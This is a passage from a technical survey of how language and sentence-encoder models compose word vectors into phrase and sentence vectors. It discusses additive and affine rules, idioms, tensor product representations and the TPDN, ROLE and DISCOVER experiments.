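Predicting a compound's vector from the model's own word vectors is a stricter test than fitting component vectors. If every compound's vector is exactly a first-word vector plus a second-word vector, fitted component vectors will reproduce the compounds perfectly. The sum of the model's own word vectors can still differ from the compound's vector, because what "book" contributes to its compounds may differ from the vector the model gives to "book" alone. Network vectors also often share a large common part, which a sum of two word vectors includes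 twice and the compound's vector includes only once.

A word also gets a different vector alone than in context, because each layer of a transformer adds information from the surrounding tokens. "Ran" has one vector by itself, another in "horse ran" and a third in "colour ran". *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) tested whether "horse ran" lies closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and whether the reverse holds for "colour ran". In BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT, even the vector at the verb's position usually moved towards the right word. The test had only 16 pairs of phrases and comparison words.

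Researchers also have to choose a vector to represent the whole phrase. They commonly use either the vector of a special token at the start of the input or the average of all the token vectors. The average is a fair target only if they run the parts through the model separately. Otherwise the target is an average of the same vectors used to predict it, which is also the flaw in An and Du's homomorphism error.

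### Phrases from parsed text

In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Emmy Liu and Graham Neubig used 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with a grammatical tree for each sentence. Each phrase splits into two parts at the top of its tree, such as "in" and "the marketplace". Because the method allows only two branches at each point, some splits are less natural, such as "green eggs and ham" into "green eggs" and "and ham". They took the vectors from the last layer of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, four language models released between 2018 and 2020.

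Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of a phrase's two parts. Liu and Neubig compared six rules: copying $a$, copying $b$, the sum $a+b$, the linear rule $\alpha_1 a+\alpha_2 b$, the affine rule $\alpha_1 a+\alpha_2 b+\beta$, and a small neural network. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are single numbers shared by all phrases, and $\beta$ is a constant. They trained the last three rules on 90% of the phrases to minimise cosine distance, and tested all six on held-out phrases.

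With averaged vectors, the affine rule's predictions reached a cosine of 0.91 for BERT and 0.998 for GPT-2, compared with 0.82 and 0.996 for plain addition. These high values are weak evidence of accuracy, because the models place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated phrases have a high cosine. Liu and Neubig therefore used an error ratio, which is the average distance between the prediction and the true phrase divided by the average distance between the prediction and a random phrase. A perfect rule has a ratio of 0, and a rule that comes no closer to the true phrase than to a random one has a ratio of 1. The table gives the ratios for averaged vectors.

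| Model | Copy first part | Copy second part | Addition | Linear | Affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Copying the second part beats addition in every row, and the affine rule improves on copying by 0.07 at most. This is probably because the second part often contains nearly all the words in these trees, as when a sentence splits into "he" and the rest of the sentence. The average over the phrase is then almost the same as the average over its second part. The same overlap would explain why longer phrases fitted better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between length and cosine for the averaged vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. A low error ratio on these phrases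 is therefore weak evidence that the models build phrases from their parts.

A high raw cosine can be misleading. The affine rule predicted DeBERTa's opening-marker vectors with a cosine of 0.9997, but its error ratio was 0.94, so the predictions were hardly closer to the right phrase than to a random one.

If these rules fail on idioms, errors should be large for phrases that people find hard to understand from their parts. To test this, Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three people rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The rank correlation between these ratings and the fit of the affine rule ranged from −0.05 to 0.19 across eight kinds of vector, and only three exceeded 0.1. In pairs where people rated the idiom less compositional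 than its match, the idiom had the larger error 60% of the time with the best vectors, compared with 50% for guessing.

Phrases that name people, places or amounts had larger errors than other phrases for all but one kind of vector. But with the opening marker, even plain phrases such as "the way" had large errors.

### Compounds in newer embedding models

Two-word compounds avoid the problem of one part containing most of the phrase. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "dumbbell", from a database with human ratings. The embeddings came from commercial models by Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and from the opening marker in BERT's last layer.

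As an example with invented vectors, let "book" be $u=(2,0,1)$, "store" $v=(0,2,1)$ and "bookstore" $w=(2,4,0)$. Simple addition predicts $(2,2,2)$, which has a cosine of 0.77 with $w$. Weighted addition predicts $\alpha u+\beta v$. The best weights for this compound are 0.5 and 1.5, which give $(1,3,2)$ and a cosine of 0.84. The residual, $(1,1,-2)$, is perpendicular to both word vectors, so no choice of weights can reduce it. Weights of 5 and 15 would give the same cosine, which doesn't depend on vector length. The actual test uses one pair of weights for all the compounds.

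Multiplication works coordinate by coordinate and gives $(0,0,1)$, which is perpendicular to "bookstore". Dilation stretches one word's vector along the direction of the other:

$$\hat w=(u\cdot u)\,v+(\lambda-1)(u\cdot v)\,u.$$

In the example, dilation gives $5v+(\lambda-1)u$, which points the same way as the best weighted sum when $\lambda=2.67$. Dilation is therefore weighted addition in which the first word's weight depends on its similarity to the second.

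The last two rules are more flexible. Ridge regression fits two matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, by least squares with a penalty on large entries. Each coordinate of the prediction can depend on all the coordinates of both word vectors, so the rule can produce vectors that no weighted sum of the two can equal. The other rule is a neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The table shows the average cosine between the predicted and actual compound vectors.

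| Rule | Prediction | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | $u+v$ | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | $\alpha u+\beta v$ | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | $u\circ v$ | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | as above | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | $W_1u+W_2v$ | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
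| Neural network | fitted | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Multiplication fails because it loses signs. If a coordinate is negative in both word vectors and in the compound's vector, the product is positive and so has the wrong sign. One large negative coordinate shared by all BERT vectors would be enough to explain multiplication's score of −0.61.

For the three newer models, addition averages a cosine of 0.772 and ridge regression 0.868. Nagar and colleagues conclude that addition does almost as well as any other rule, since it reaches 89% of the best cosine. The gap is wider in the residuals. A prediction with cosine $c$, scaled to its best length, leaves a share $1-c^2$ of the phrase vector's squared length unexplained. By this measure, addition leaves about 27% unexplained for Google's model and ridge regression 15%. For OpenAI's model, the shares are 63% and 41%.

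However, part of the gap may be due to overfitting. Nagar and colleagues report separate training and test compounds only for the neural network. With OpenAI's vectors, ridge regression predicts each coordinate from 6,144 inputs, and there are only 8,956 compounds. Even with random data, ordinary regression with that many inputs would explain about two thirds of the variance in the data it was fitted to. Overfitting could also explain why a linear rule beat the neural network, a result that surprised Nagar and colleagues.

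Predictions by addition have the highest cosines with the actual compound vectors in BERT, yet they judge BERT the least compositional of the four models because its vectors for two random compounds are also close together. To account for this, they compare the cosines between predictions and compounds with the cosines of 1,000 random pairs of compounds, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as their overlap shrinks. For addition, the divergence is 0.29 in BERT and at least 0.819 in the newer models.

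This supports the conclusion about BERT, but the measure can't be used to rank the rules within the newer models. In those models, every rule scores between 0.818 and 0.831, except multiplication, for which the study gives no divergence. If the researchers computed the divergence with natural logarithms and took its square root, as common software does, the maximum possible score is 0.833, so these scores are almost as high as they can be. Random pairs are also an easy baseline, since they usually share no word.

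A harder comparison used 12 colours and 25 nouns. For "red ball", the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to the phrase than either word alone in the Google and Mistral models, so both words contributed to the match. The sum was also closer than the sentence "ball is red-colored", and only "red-colored ball" was closer than the sum. In OpenAI's model, the sum was no longer clearly closer than the sentences.

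### What a large residual means

Comparing the residual of "bookstore" in the example, $(1,1,-2)$, with those of other compounds can help identify its cause. If nearly all compounds have the same residual, the rule is wrong, and adding a constant would fix it. If only compounds with "store" share it, "store" contributes something different in compounds than it does alone, which is a context effect. If no other compound shares it, "bookstore" may have a meaning of its own, as idioms do, although random noise would look the same.

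Including a constant in the affine rule reduced the error on phrases the rule was not fitted to for all four models in the first table, most clearly for GPT-2. The neural network did slightly worse than the affine rule for three of the four, so the affine rule's remaining errors probably don't come from a simple non-linear effect. A larger or better-trained network might still capture one.

Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, measured the shifts that compounds with the same word have in common. They used Mandarin compounds and vectors that do not change with context. In English terms, they would take "bookshelf" minus "shelf", "bookcase" minus "case" and so on, and average the differences to get a shift $\bar d_1$ for "book" as a first word. "Store" gets a shift $\bar d_2$ as a second word in the same way. The prediction is

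$$\hat w=\tfrac12\big[(u+\bar d_1)+(v+\bar d_2)\big].$$

This is still a sum with one term per word, but each term combines a given vector with a fitted one. On held-out compounds, the vector nearest to the prediction was the right one 17% of the time with shifts and 16% with fitted matrices like those of ridge regression. Shifts did better for two-character words (17% to 14%). Matrices did better for three-character words (53% to 47%), where many parts occur in only one compound, so there is nothing to average. Word-specific shifts therefore work about as well as a general matrix overall, but both methods miss most two-character compounds.

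The shifts did much better on the compounds used to compute them, scoring 38% on two-character words compared with 18% for the matrices. This is partly circular, because each compound's own vector enters the averages. If neither of a compound's words occurs in any other compound, the formula returns that compound's own vector. Shen and Baayen also found that compound vectors are much shorter than the sum of their word vectors, an error that cosine doesn't measure because it ignores length.

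Invented compounds give a rough idea of how much of the error comes from idiomatic meanings. Nagar and colleagues joined words at random into 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough", which have no established meaning. With Mistral's vectors, addition had an average cosine of 0.862 for the invented compounds and 0.854 for the real ones. If idiomatic meanings caused most of the error, the real compounds should have fitted much worse. Nagar and colleagues infer that the additive structure comes from the models' architecture and not from their training, but the models had already learned "zoo" and "dough" in training, so separating the effects of architecture and training would require a comparison with untrained networks.

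In the Google, Mistral and OpenAI models, cosines were also higher for compounds that people rated as more predictable from their parts. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.28, so predictability accounted for at most 8% of the variation. For BERT, the correlation was −0.11. In OpenAI's model, cosines were lower when the first word was common, and that correlation (−0.19) was nearly as strong as the one with predictability (0.23).

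A model may fail to represent an idiom's meaning, so a small residual does not show that a phrase is literal. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) replaced compounds in sentences with either a true synonym or synonyms of the separate words. For example, they replaced "eager beaver" with "hardworking person" or "restless rodent". If the vectors captured idioms, true synonyms should be equally close for idiomatic and literal compounds. Instead, they were closer for literal ones, and closeness correlated with literalness at 0.36 to 0.67 in natural English sentences across eight models, from word2vec to LLaMA-2. Word-by-word synonyms should have been close only for literal compounds, but the correlations for these synonyms were at most 0.29, and BERT's was −0.40.

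A small residual also doesn't show that the model captures how the words combine. Yu and Ettinger took 410 pairs of phrases with the same words in opposite orders and compared the similarity of their vectors in five transformers with human similarity ratings. A plain sum gives both phrases the same vector, whether they mean nearly the same ("adult female" and "female adult") or not ("law school" and "school law"). The transformers' similarities often had roughly zero correlation with the ratings. When the phrases appeared in sentences, the highest correlation was still below 0.3. The models were all from 2020 or earlier, but the result shows that addition can succeed just because a phrase vector reflects which words are present.

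Changing one word at a time gives better evidence of an idiom than the size of a residual. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) compared "That was a piece of cake" with "That was a slice of cake" in Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google. The literal meanings are nearly identical, so any rule that combines similar word vectors smoothly should predict similar results. By the fourth layer, the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with "That was easy", while the variants stayed below about 0.45. The difference must come from the particular combination of words, since the rest of the sentence is the same.

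Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and measured the total probability of next words that fit the figurative reading and of those that fit the literal one. When they replaced the output of one early attention layer at the idiom with its average over all the test sentences, the probability of the figurative words fell by 0.30 and that of the literal words rose by 0.16. Such replacements had almost no effect from about the fourth layer on. Both readings remained available to the model, and an earlier sentence could favour one of them.

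The vector for an idiom like this depends on the sentence, so the idiom has no single residual. A test that embeds the phrase alone measures only the reading that the model defaults to without context. To separate the effect of the figurative meaning from errors in the rule, one could fit the rule to phrases in sentences and then compare the residuals of "kick the bucket" in stories about a death and stories about an angry man. The words and the rule would be the same in both, so a residual that was larger only in the stories about a death would come from the figurative meaning, provided that literal phrases such as "kick the container" showed no similar change.

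## Tensor product approximations of sequence and sentence vectors

The sum of the word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Adding a vector for each position does not separate them, because dog + first + man + third has the same terms as man + first + dog + third. One remedy is to use a different vector for each pair of a word and a position, such as "dog in first place". The sentence vector is still a sum, but the two sentences now have different terms. However, a vocabulary of 10,000 words in 20 positions needs 200,000 vectors, and the vectors for "dog" in first place and "dog" in third place may be unrelated.

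Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, proposed a more economical scheme, the tensor product representation (TPR). He set it out at length in 1990 in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. A TPR treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, and the roles they occupy, such as positions. Each filler has one vector $f$ and each role has one vector $r$, so 10,000 words and 20 positions need only 10,020 vectors. The tensor product $f\otimes r$ is a table containing every coordinate of $f$ multiplied by every coordinate of $r$. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

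$$\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i.$$

Take the two-word sequence "dog, man", with invented vectors (1, 2) for "dog", (3, 1) for "man", (1, 0) for first place and (1, 1) for second place. With a row for each coordinate of the filler, the sum is

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dog}\,\otimes\,\text{first}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{man}\,\otimes\,\text{second}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

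The reverse order, "man, dog", gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is (4, 3) in both tables, which is the plain sum of the two words. The second column differs, so the word order can be recovered. To find the first word, we multiply the table by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the role vector for first place and 0 with the role vector for second place. Here that vector is (1, −1), and multiplying the first table by it gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is "dog". This operation, called unbinding, is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

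If a third place had the role vector (2, 1), the sum of the other two role vectors, "dog" in third place would have the same table as "dog" in both first and second place. If all the role vectors were equal, the table would depend only on the sum of the word vectors. Researchers call that case a bag of words, because it records which words are present but not where.

### The decomposition network as an additive model

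Smolensky proposed TPRs as a way to design networks. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at similar representations through training. Their tensor product decomposition network (TPDN) approximates an existing embedding by

$$M\Big(\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i r_i\otimes f_i\Big)\Big).$$

Flattening joins the rows of the table end to end into a single list, and the matrix $M$ turns that list into a vector with the same number of entries as the embedding. The researchers decide beforehand which role each filler has. Gradient descent then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and $M$ to minimise the squared distance to the actual embeddings.

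Despite the multiplication, this is an additive model. Flattening and multiplying by $M$ both preserve sums, so the approximation equals

$$\sum_i x_{f_i:r_i},\qquad x_{f:r}=M\big(\mathrm{flatten}(r\otimes f)\big),$$

with one component vector $x_{f:r}$ for each filler-role pair. The attribute matrix has a column for every pair, such as "5 in second place". For a fixed role, $x_{f:r}$ is a matrix times the filler vector, so with two positions the formula reduces to the rule $Au+Bv$ that Andreas used.

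Unlike a general additive model, a tensor product approximation constrains the pair vectors if the filler and role vectors are short. If they are long enough for all the fillers to be linearly independent, and likewise all the roles, $M$ can send each pair to any vector. This was the case in the main digit experiments of McCoy and colleagues, which represented each of ten digits and six positions with a 20-dimensional vector. Ordinary least squares with 60 free component vectors would therefore have fitted the embeddings equally well, using 3,600 parameters instead of about 24,000. The digit experiments with simple positions test whether embeddings are sums over digit-position pairs, but provide no separate evidence for the tensor product.

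The constraint does take effect with fewer dimensions. For a network that reverses sequences, the approximation reached an accuracy of 0.99 with ten dimensions for digits and six for positions. Reducing the position vectors to five, four and three dimensions lowered the accuracy to 0.67, 0.37 and 0.14, even though the digit vectors had more dimensions. Six position vectors need at least six dimensions to be linearly independent. The digit vectors tolerated compression better, and accuracy was still 0.82 when they had three dimensions. This is probably because only one digit occupies each position, so the digit vectors have to be distinguishable but not independent, whereas the contributions of all six positions overlap in the same sum.

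Without the matrix $M$, accuracy was close to zero for every combination of dimensions. The network's coordinates would then have to match the entries of the table one by one, and nothing in training makes them do so.

### Copying, reversing and sorting digits

McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 sequences of one to six digits and used 40,000 for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing. They first trained recurrent networks, which read the input one digit at a time and update a vector after each. The first part of such a network, the encoder, compresses the sequence into 60 numbers, and the second part, the decoder, produces the output from those numbers alone. A network that reproduces its input is called an autoencoder.

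They then fitted TPDNs to the encoder's vectors with six role schemes, which the sequence 3, 1, 1, 6 illustrates:

| Scheme | What determines a digit's role | Roles of 3, 1, 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Place counted from the start | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Right-to-left | Place counted from the end | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Bidirectional | Both places | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) |
| Wickelroles | The neighbouring digits | #\_1, 3\_1, 1\_6, 1\_# |
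| Tree | Branches (left or right) leading to the digit | L, RLL, RLR, RR |
| Bag of words | Nothing | All the same |

To score a scheme, they replaced the encoder with the fitted TPDN and left the original decoder unchanged. Substitution accuracy is the share of test sequences for which the decoder produces the entire output correctly. The table gives averages over five networks for each task. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends, so that 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 becomes 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5.

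| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (autoencoder) | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The networks themselves were at least 99.9% accurate on every task, so a sum of digit-position vectors can replace the whole recurrent computation with almost no loss of accuracy if the roles are bidirectional.

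Bidirectional roles fit a separate set of component vectors for each sequence length, because a role such as "second from the left and third from the right" exists only in sequences of four digits. Within one length, left-to-right and right-to-left roles are equivalent, because each position from the left is also a fixed position from the right. The gap between them for copying (0.87 versus 0.11) therefore comes entirely from how vectors for different lengths are related. In the copying network, a given digit contributes nearly the same vector at every length when it comes first, but not when it comes last.

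In the three tasks that depend on order, the successful scheme was the one whose roles determine where each digit goes in the output. For copying, the role is the digit's position from the left, and for reversing, it is the position from the right. Interleaving requires both the position from the left and the length of the sequence, which only bidirectional roles supply. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and there a bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. McCoy and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn to represent order only if their task requires it.

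None of the six schemes worked well for one kind of network, in which the encoder and decoder were both bidirectional. The encoder used 30 numbers for each direction. On copying, bidirectional roles did best, but no scheme exceeded 0.18. The network itself copied only 83% of sequences correctly, so it may have had too little room to store them reliably. It may also have used roles that nobody tried, or its encoding may not have been a sum of this kind.

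Swapping encoders and decoders between networks showed that the decoder mattered more. A two-way encoder with an ordinary decoder gave 0.92 on copying, while an ordinary encoder with a two-way decoder gave at most 0.40. Networks with a tree-shaped encoder and decoder reached 0.96 with tree roles and stayed below 0.10 with every other scheme. Tree roles also worked best when a tree decoder was paired with an ordinary encoder (0.88). However, the decoder is also used for scoring, so a two-way decoder might give lower scores because it is more sensitive to errors, even if the vectors it receives are just as additive.

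### What the decoder adds to the error measure

Reconstruction error depends only on the size of a deviation, but a decoder may be much more sensitive to some deviations than to others of the same size. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted tensor product approximations to sequence vectors from three types of recurrent network, which they had trained to copy and reverse sequences of six symbols. The approximations had an average R² of 0.94 and a substitution accuracy of 99.97%. About 6% of the variance was therefore not additive, but the decoders almost always worked without it.

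An approximation can also have a high R² but decode poorly. Suppose that 99% of the variance in a set of embeddings depends on which digits are present and 1% on their order. A bag of words could then reach an R² of 0.99, but the decoder would usually fail because the approximation contains no information about order. R² alone would make this approximation look better than the one with an R² of 0.94.

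Substitution also differs from probing because it tests whether the approximation preserves information in a form that the network can use. Zhang and McCoy found that, in some of these networks, linear probes could not reliably identify the symbol at certain positions, although the decoder produced the whole sequence correctly from the approximation. A decoder is non-linear and can use information that a linear probe misses.

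Substitution accuracy can be high even when the residual is substantial. The decoder only has to choose the right digit, so it can correct small errors, and a different task might depend on information that this decoder ignores. It is therefore best to report substitution accuracy together with the size of the residual.

A good fit also doesn't identify the roles that a network uses. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that uses left-to-right roles. Bidirectional roles would fit it perfectly too, since the fit can assign the same vector to all roles with the same position from the left. A successful role scheme contains all the distinctions the decoder needs, but may also contain distinctions it doesn't need. They also note that other ways of binding fillers to roles, such as those in holographic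 reduced representations, are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear transformation, so a good fit doesn't show which kind of binding the network uses.

If every sequence had its own set of roles, the fit could memorise them all, like the lookup table in Andreas's second remark. Testing on new sequences guards against this, and the failure of some role schemes is also evidence against it. In a later experiment with letters, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues used 729 Wickelroles and 21 bidirectional roles, yet the bidirectional roles always did better, so the number of parameters alone does not explain the scores.

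### Sentence encoders and the bag of words

McCoy and colleagues applied the same method to four existing sentence encoders. InferSent and SPINN were trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model (SST) to rate film reviews. SPINN and SST combine words along a grammatical tree. Each TPDN started from its encoder's word vectors, because learning filler vectors from scratch had worked poorly.

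The encoders' vectors differ in length and scale, so the researchers divided each squared error by the error of a TPDN fitted to random vectors. A value of 1 means the real embeddings are no easier to approximate than random ones.

| Roles | InferSent | Skip-thought | SST | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Left-to-right | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Right-to-left | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
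| Bidirectional | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Tree | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

For InferSent and Skip-thought, a bag of words does nearly as well as the best scheme. But for the two tree-based encoders, tree roles reduce the error by 37% and 28%. The low errors overall are weaker evidence, because real embeddings could have lower errors than random vectors just by lying close to their mean. Comparing the schemes with one another avoids this problem.

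These encoders have no decoder that reproduces the sentence, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors and then tested them on the approximations. The role scheme made no marked difference in rating reviews, recognising paraphrases or judging similarity, but it mattered more in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, InferSent's accuracy fell from 84% to 72% with bidirectional roles and to 66% with a bag of words. SPINN's fell from 79% to 69% with tree roles and to 54% with a bag of words. Skip-thought's fell from 73% to about 35% with every scheme, where guessing would give 33%, so none of the approximations preserved the information its classifier relied on.

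The result resembles the one for sorting. Models that ignore word order can do well on the tasks used to train and evaluate sentence encoders, so training did little to make the encoders represent it. The comparison can also understate how well an encoder represents order. In ordinary text, the order can usually be guessed from the words, and few sentences have a counterpart with the same words and a different meaning, so a bag of words could account for most of the variance even if the encoder represented order quite well.

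McCoy and colleagues therefore added a test in which order matters. It uses analogies like those for single words, but between sentences:

I see now − I see = you know now − you know.

With left-to-right roles, the first two words cancel on each side and leave "now in third place", so the equation holds. With right-to-left roles, "see" is second from the end in "I see now" but last in "I see", so it does not cancel and the equation fails. The equation also fails with bidirectional roles, for the same reason, but holds for a bag of words. The researchers sorted many such analogies by the schemes under which they hold, and measured the distance between the two sides, divided by the average distance between the sentence vectors.

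| Analogies that hold with | InferSent | Skip-thought | SST | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right roles | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Right-to-left roles | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Bidirectional roles | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Tree roles | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| A bag of words | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The distances in the last row are the largest for all four encoders. They would be zero if the vectors were pure bags of words, so the vectors do depend on structure. Any analogy that holds with bidirectional roles also holds with left-to-right and right-to-left roles, so a network that uses any of the three should have its smallest distances on these analogies. The low values for bidirectional roles therefore don't show which of the three an encoder uses. Even these values are a quarter to nearly a half of the average distance between sentences, so none of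 the encoders is close to an exact sum over words and positions.

### Learning the roles

A TPDN can test only the role schemes that researchers specify in advance. When every scheme fails, as with the two-way network, the reason may be that nobody has tried the right one. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with ROLE, a method that learns the roles together with the vectors. A second recurrent network reads the input and assigns each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors. A penalty during training pushes the weights towards a single role per word.

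They tested it on SCAN, an artificial language of commands. The input "jump opposite left", for example, requires the actions turn left, turn left, jump. The target network translated 98.5% of test commands correctly. Substitution accuracies were as follows:

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, mixtures allowed | 94.8% |
| Learned, one role per word, TPDN refitted | 92.4% |
| Learned, mixtures replaced by the strongest role | 81.7% |
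| Wickelroles | 44.0% |
| Bidirectional | 10.7% |
| Right-to-left | 7.0% |
| Left-to-right | 6.7% |
| Bag of words | 4.5% |
| Tree | 4.3% |

With the hand-made schemes alone, one would have concluded that the network's vectors were not sums of this kind.

Soulos and colleagues then interpreted the learned roles by hand and wrote rules that predicted all the roles in 98.7% of test commands. One role belongs only to the word "and", and another occurs only in commands with "after". In those commands, the word just before "after" always has role 8, and the last word of the command has role 46. Marking these two positions is useful because words such as "twice" occur there, and because the decoder has to output the actions for the two parts of the command in reverse order.

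The learned roles also weaken the claim of additivity. In an additive model with fixed positions, the vector for "twice" in fourth place is the same whatever the other words are. Here the role of "twice", and therefore its component vector, depends on whether "after" occurs elsewhere in the command. The component vectors are still summed, but a non-linear network has already used the rest of the command to compute them. Mixtures of roles allow the most dependence on context because they can vary continuously from one command to the next, so the 92.4% with one discrete role per word is the more convincing result.

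Editing the vectors gave stronger evidence than replacing them. To change "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", the researchers subtracted the component vector for "opposite" in its role from the encoder's actual vector and added the one for "around". The decoder then usually produced the actions for the new command, and accuracy stayed high over several successive changes. These edits leave the residual in the vector, so they can work even if it is large. Their success shows that the decoder responds to each component separately.

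Learned roles made little difference for the four sentence encoders. Compared with a bag of words, they lowered the squared error by 7% for InferSent, 21% for SPINN and 41% for SST, and raised it by 5% for Skip-thought. Tree roles already gave most of the gain for SST. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence in these results that the encoders represent sentences compositionally. They also cite Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who fitted TPDNs to the vector of BERT's opening marker and found that tree roles did better than left-to-right or right-to-left roles.

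### Transformers and language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues revived the method in 2026 under the name DISCOVER. They first repeated the early experiments on letter sequences with four kinds of network, including transformers. One variant forced the transformer to store the whole sequence in a single vector. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.97 in the other. Additive sequence vectors are therefore not limited to recurrent networks.

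Language models produce a vector for every token at every layer, so it is less clear which vector represents a sentence. Both 2026 studies used the vector of the final full stop, because earlier work had found that it contains information about the preceding text. Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The template is fixed, so subject, verb and object are three attributes, like colour and shape, and R² has its usual meaning. R² exceeded 0.90 for three embedding models and 0.60 for three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that the language models scored lower because they are not trained to represent a sentence in the vector of its full stop.

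McCoy, Soulos and colleagues examined seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from the vector of the full stop, then gave it a tensor product approximation of that vector instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder made no mistakes. For longer sentences with varying grammar, bidirectional roles did better than grammatical ones, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. The vector of the full stop therefore seems to represent word order more than syntax.

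On these longer sentences, the decoder often did better with the approximation than with the vectors it was trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 0.96 with the approximation and 0.71 with the real vectors. The researchers infer that the real vectors follow the additive structure imperfectly and that the approximation removes the noise. This is plausible, because fitting to 200,000 sentences averages out variation that does not depend on the words and their roles. Since an approximation can score higher than the vector it approximates, substitution accuracy does not measure how close the two are.

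A decoder trained for the purpose can show what information a vector contains, but not whether the language model uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS with tensor product approximations while it did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short programs and rephrased sentences in three ways. At every layer, they replaced the vectors of all input tokens except the fixed wording of each task. The best scheme approximated each token's vector as a sum over that token and all earlier ones. Each role combined the position of the token in the sum with the position of the token whose vector was being approximated, such as "the subject noun, within the vector of the object's adjective". With these roles, GPT-OSS lost at most 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, in arithmetic.

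These roles are detailed and were handwritten separately for each task. Because each role also includes the position of the token whose vector is being approximated, the scheme in effect fits a separate additive model for each position, which allows much more freedom than a single set of word-position vectors would. Simpler bidirectional roles also approximated the vectors reasonably well, but did worse on all six tasks.

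Edits to single components also changed the model's answers as predicted. For the sum −2 + 3 × (−4), replacing the component for 3 with the one for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 98% of the time. Changing only the role of "polite", to move it from the object of a sentence to the subject, also succeeded 98% of the time. The average over 31 types of edit was 90%. Changing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's vectors, but changing a role often failed unless they also edited the vectors of other tokens. Information about structure is apparently spread across more tokens than information about words.

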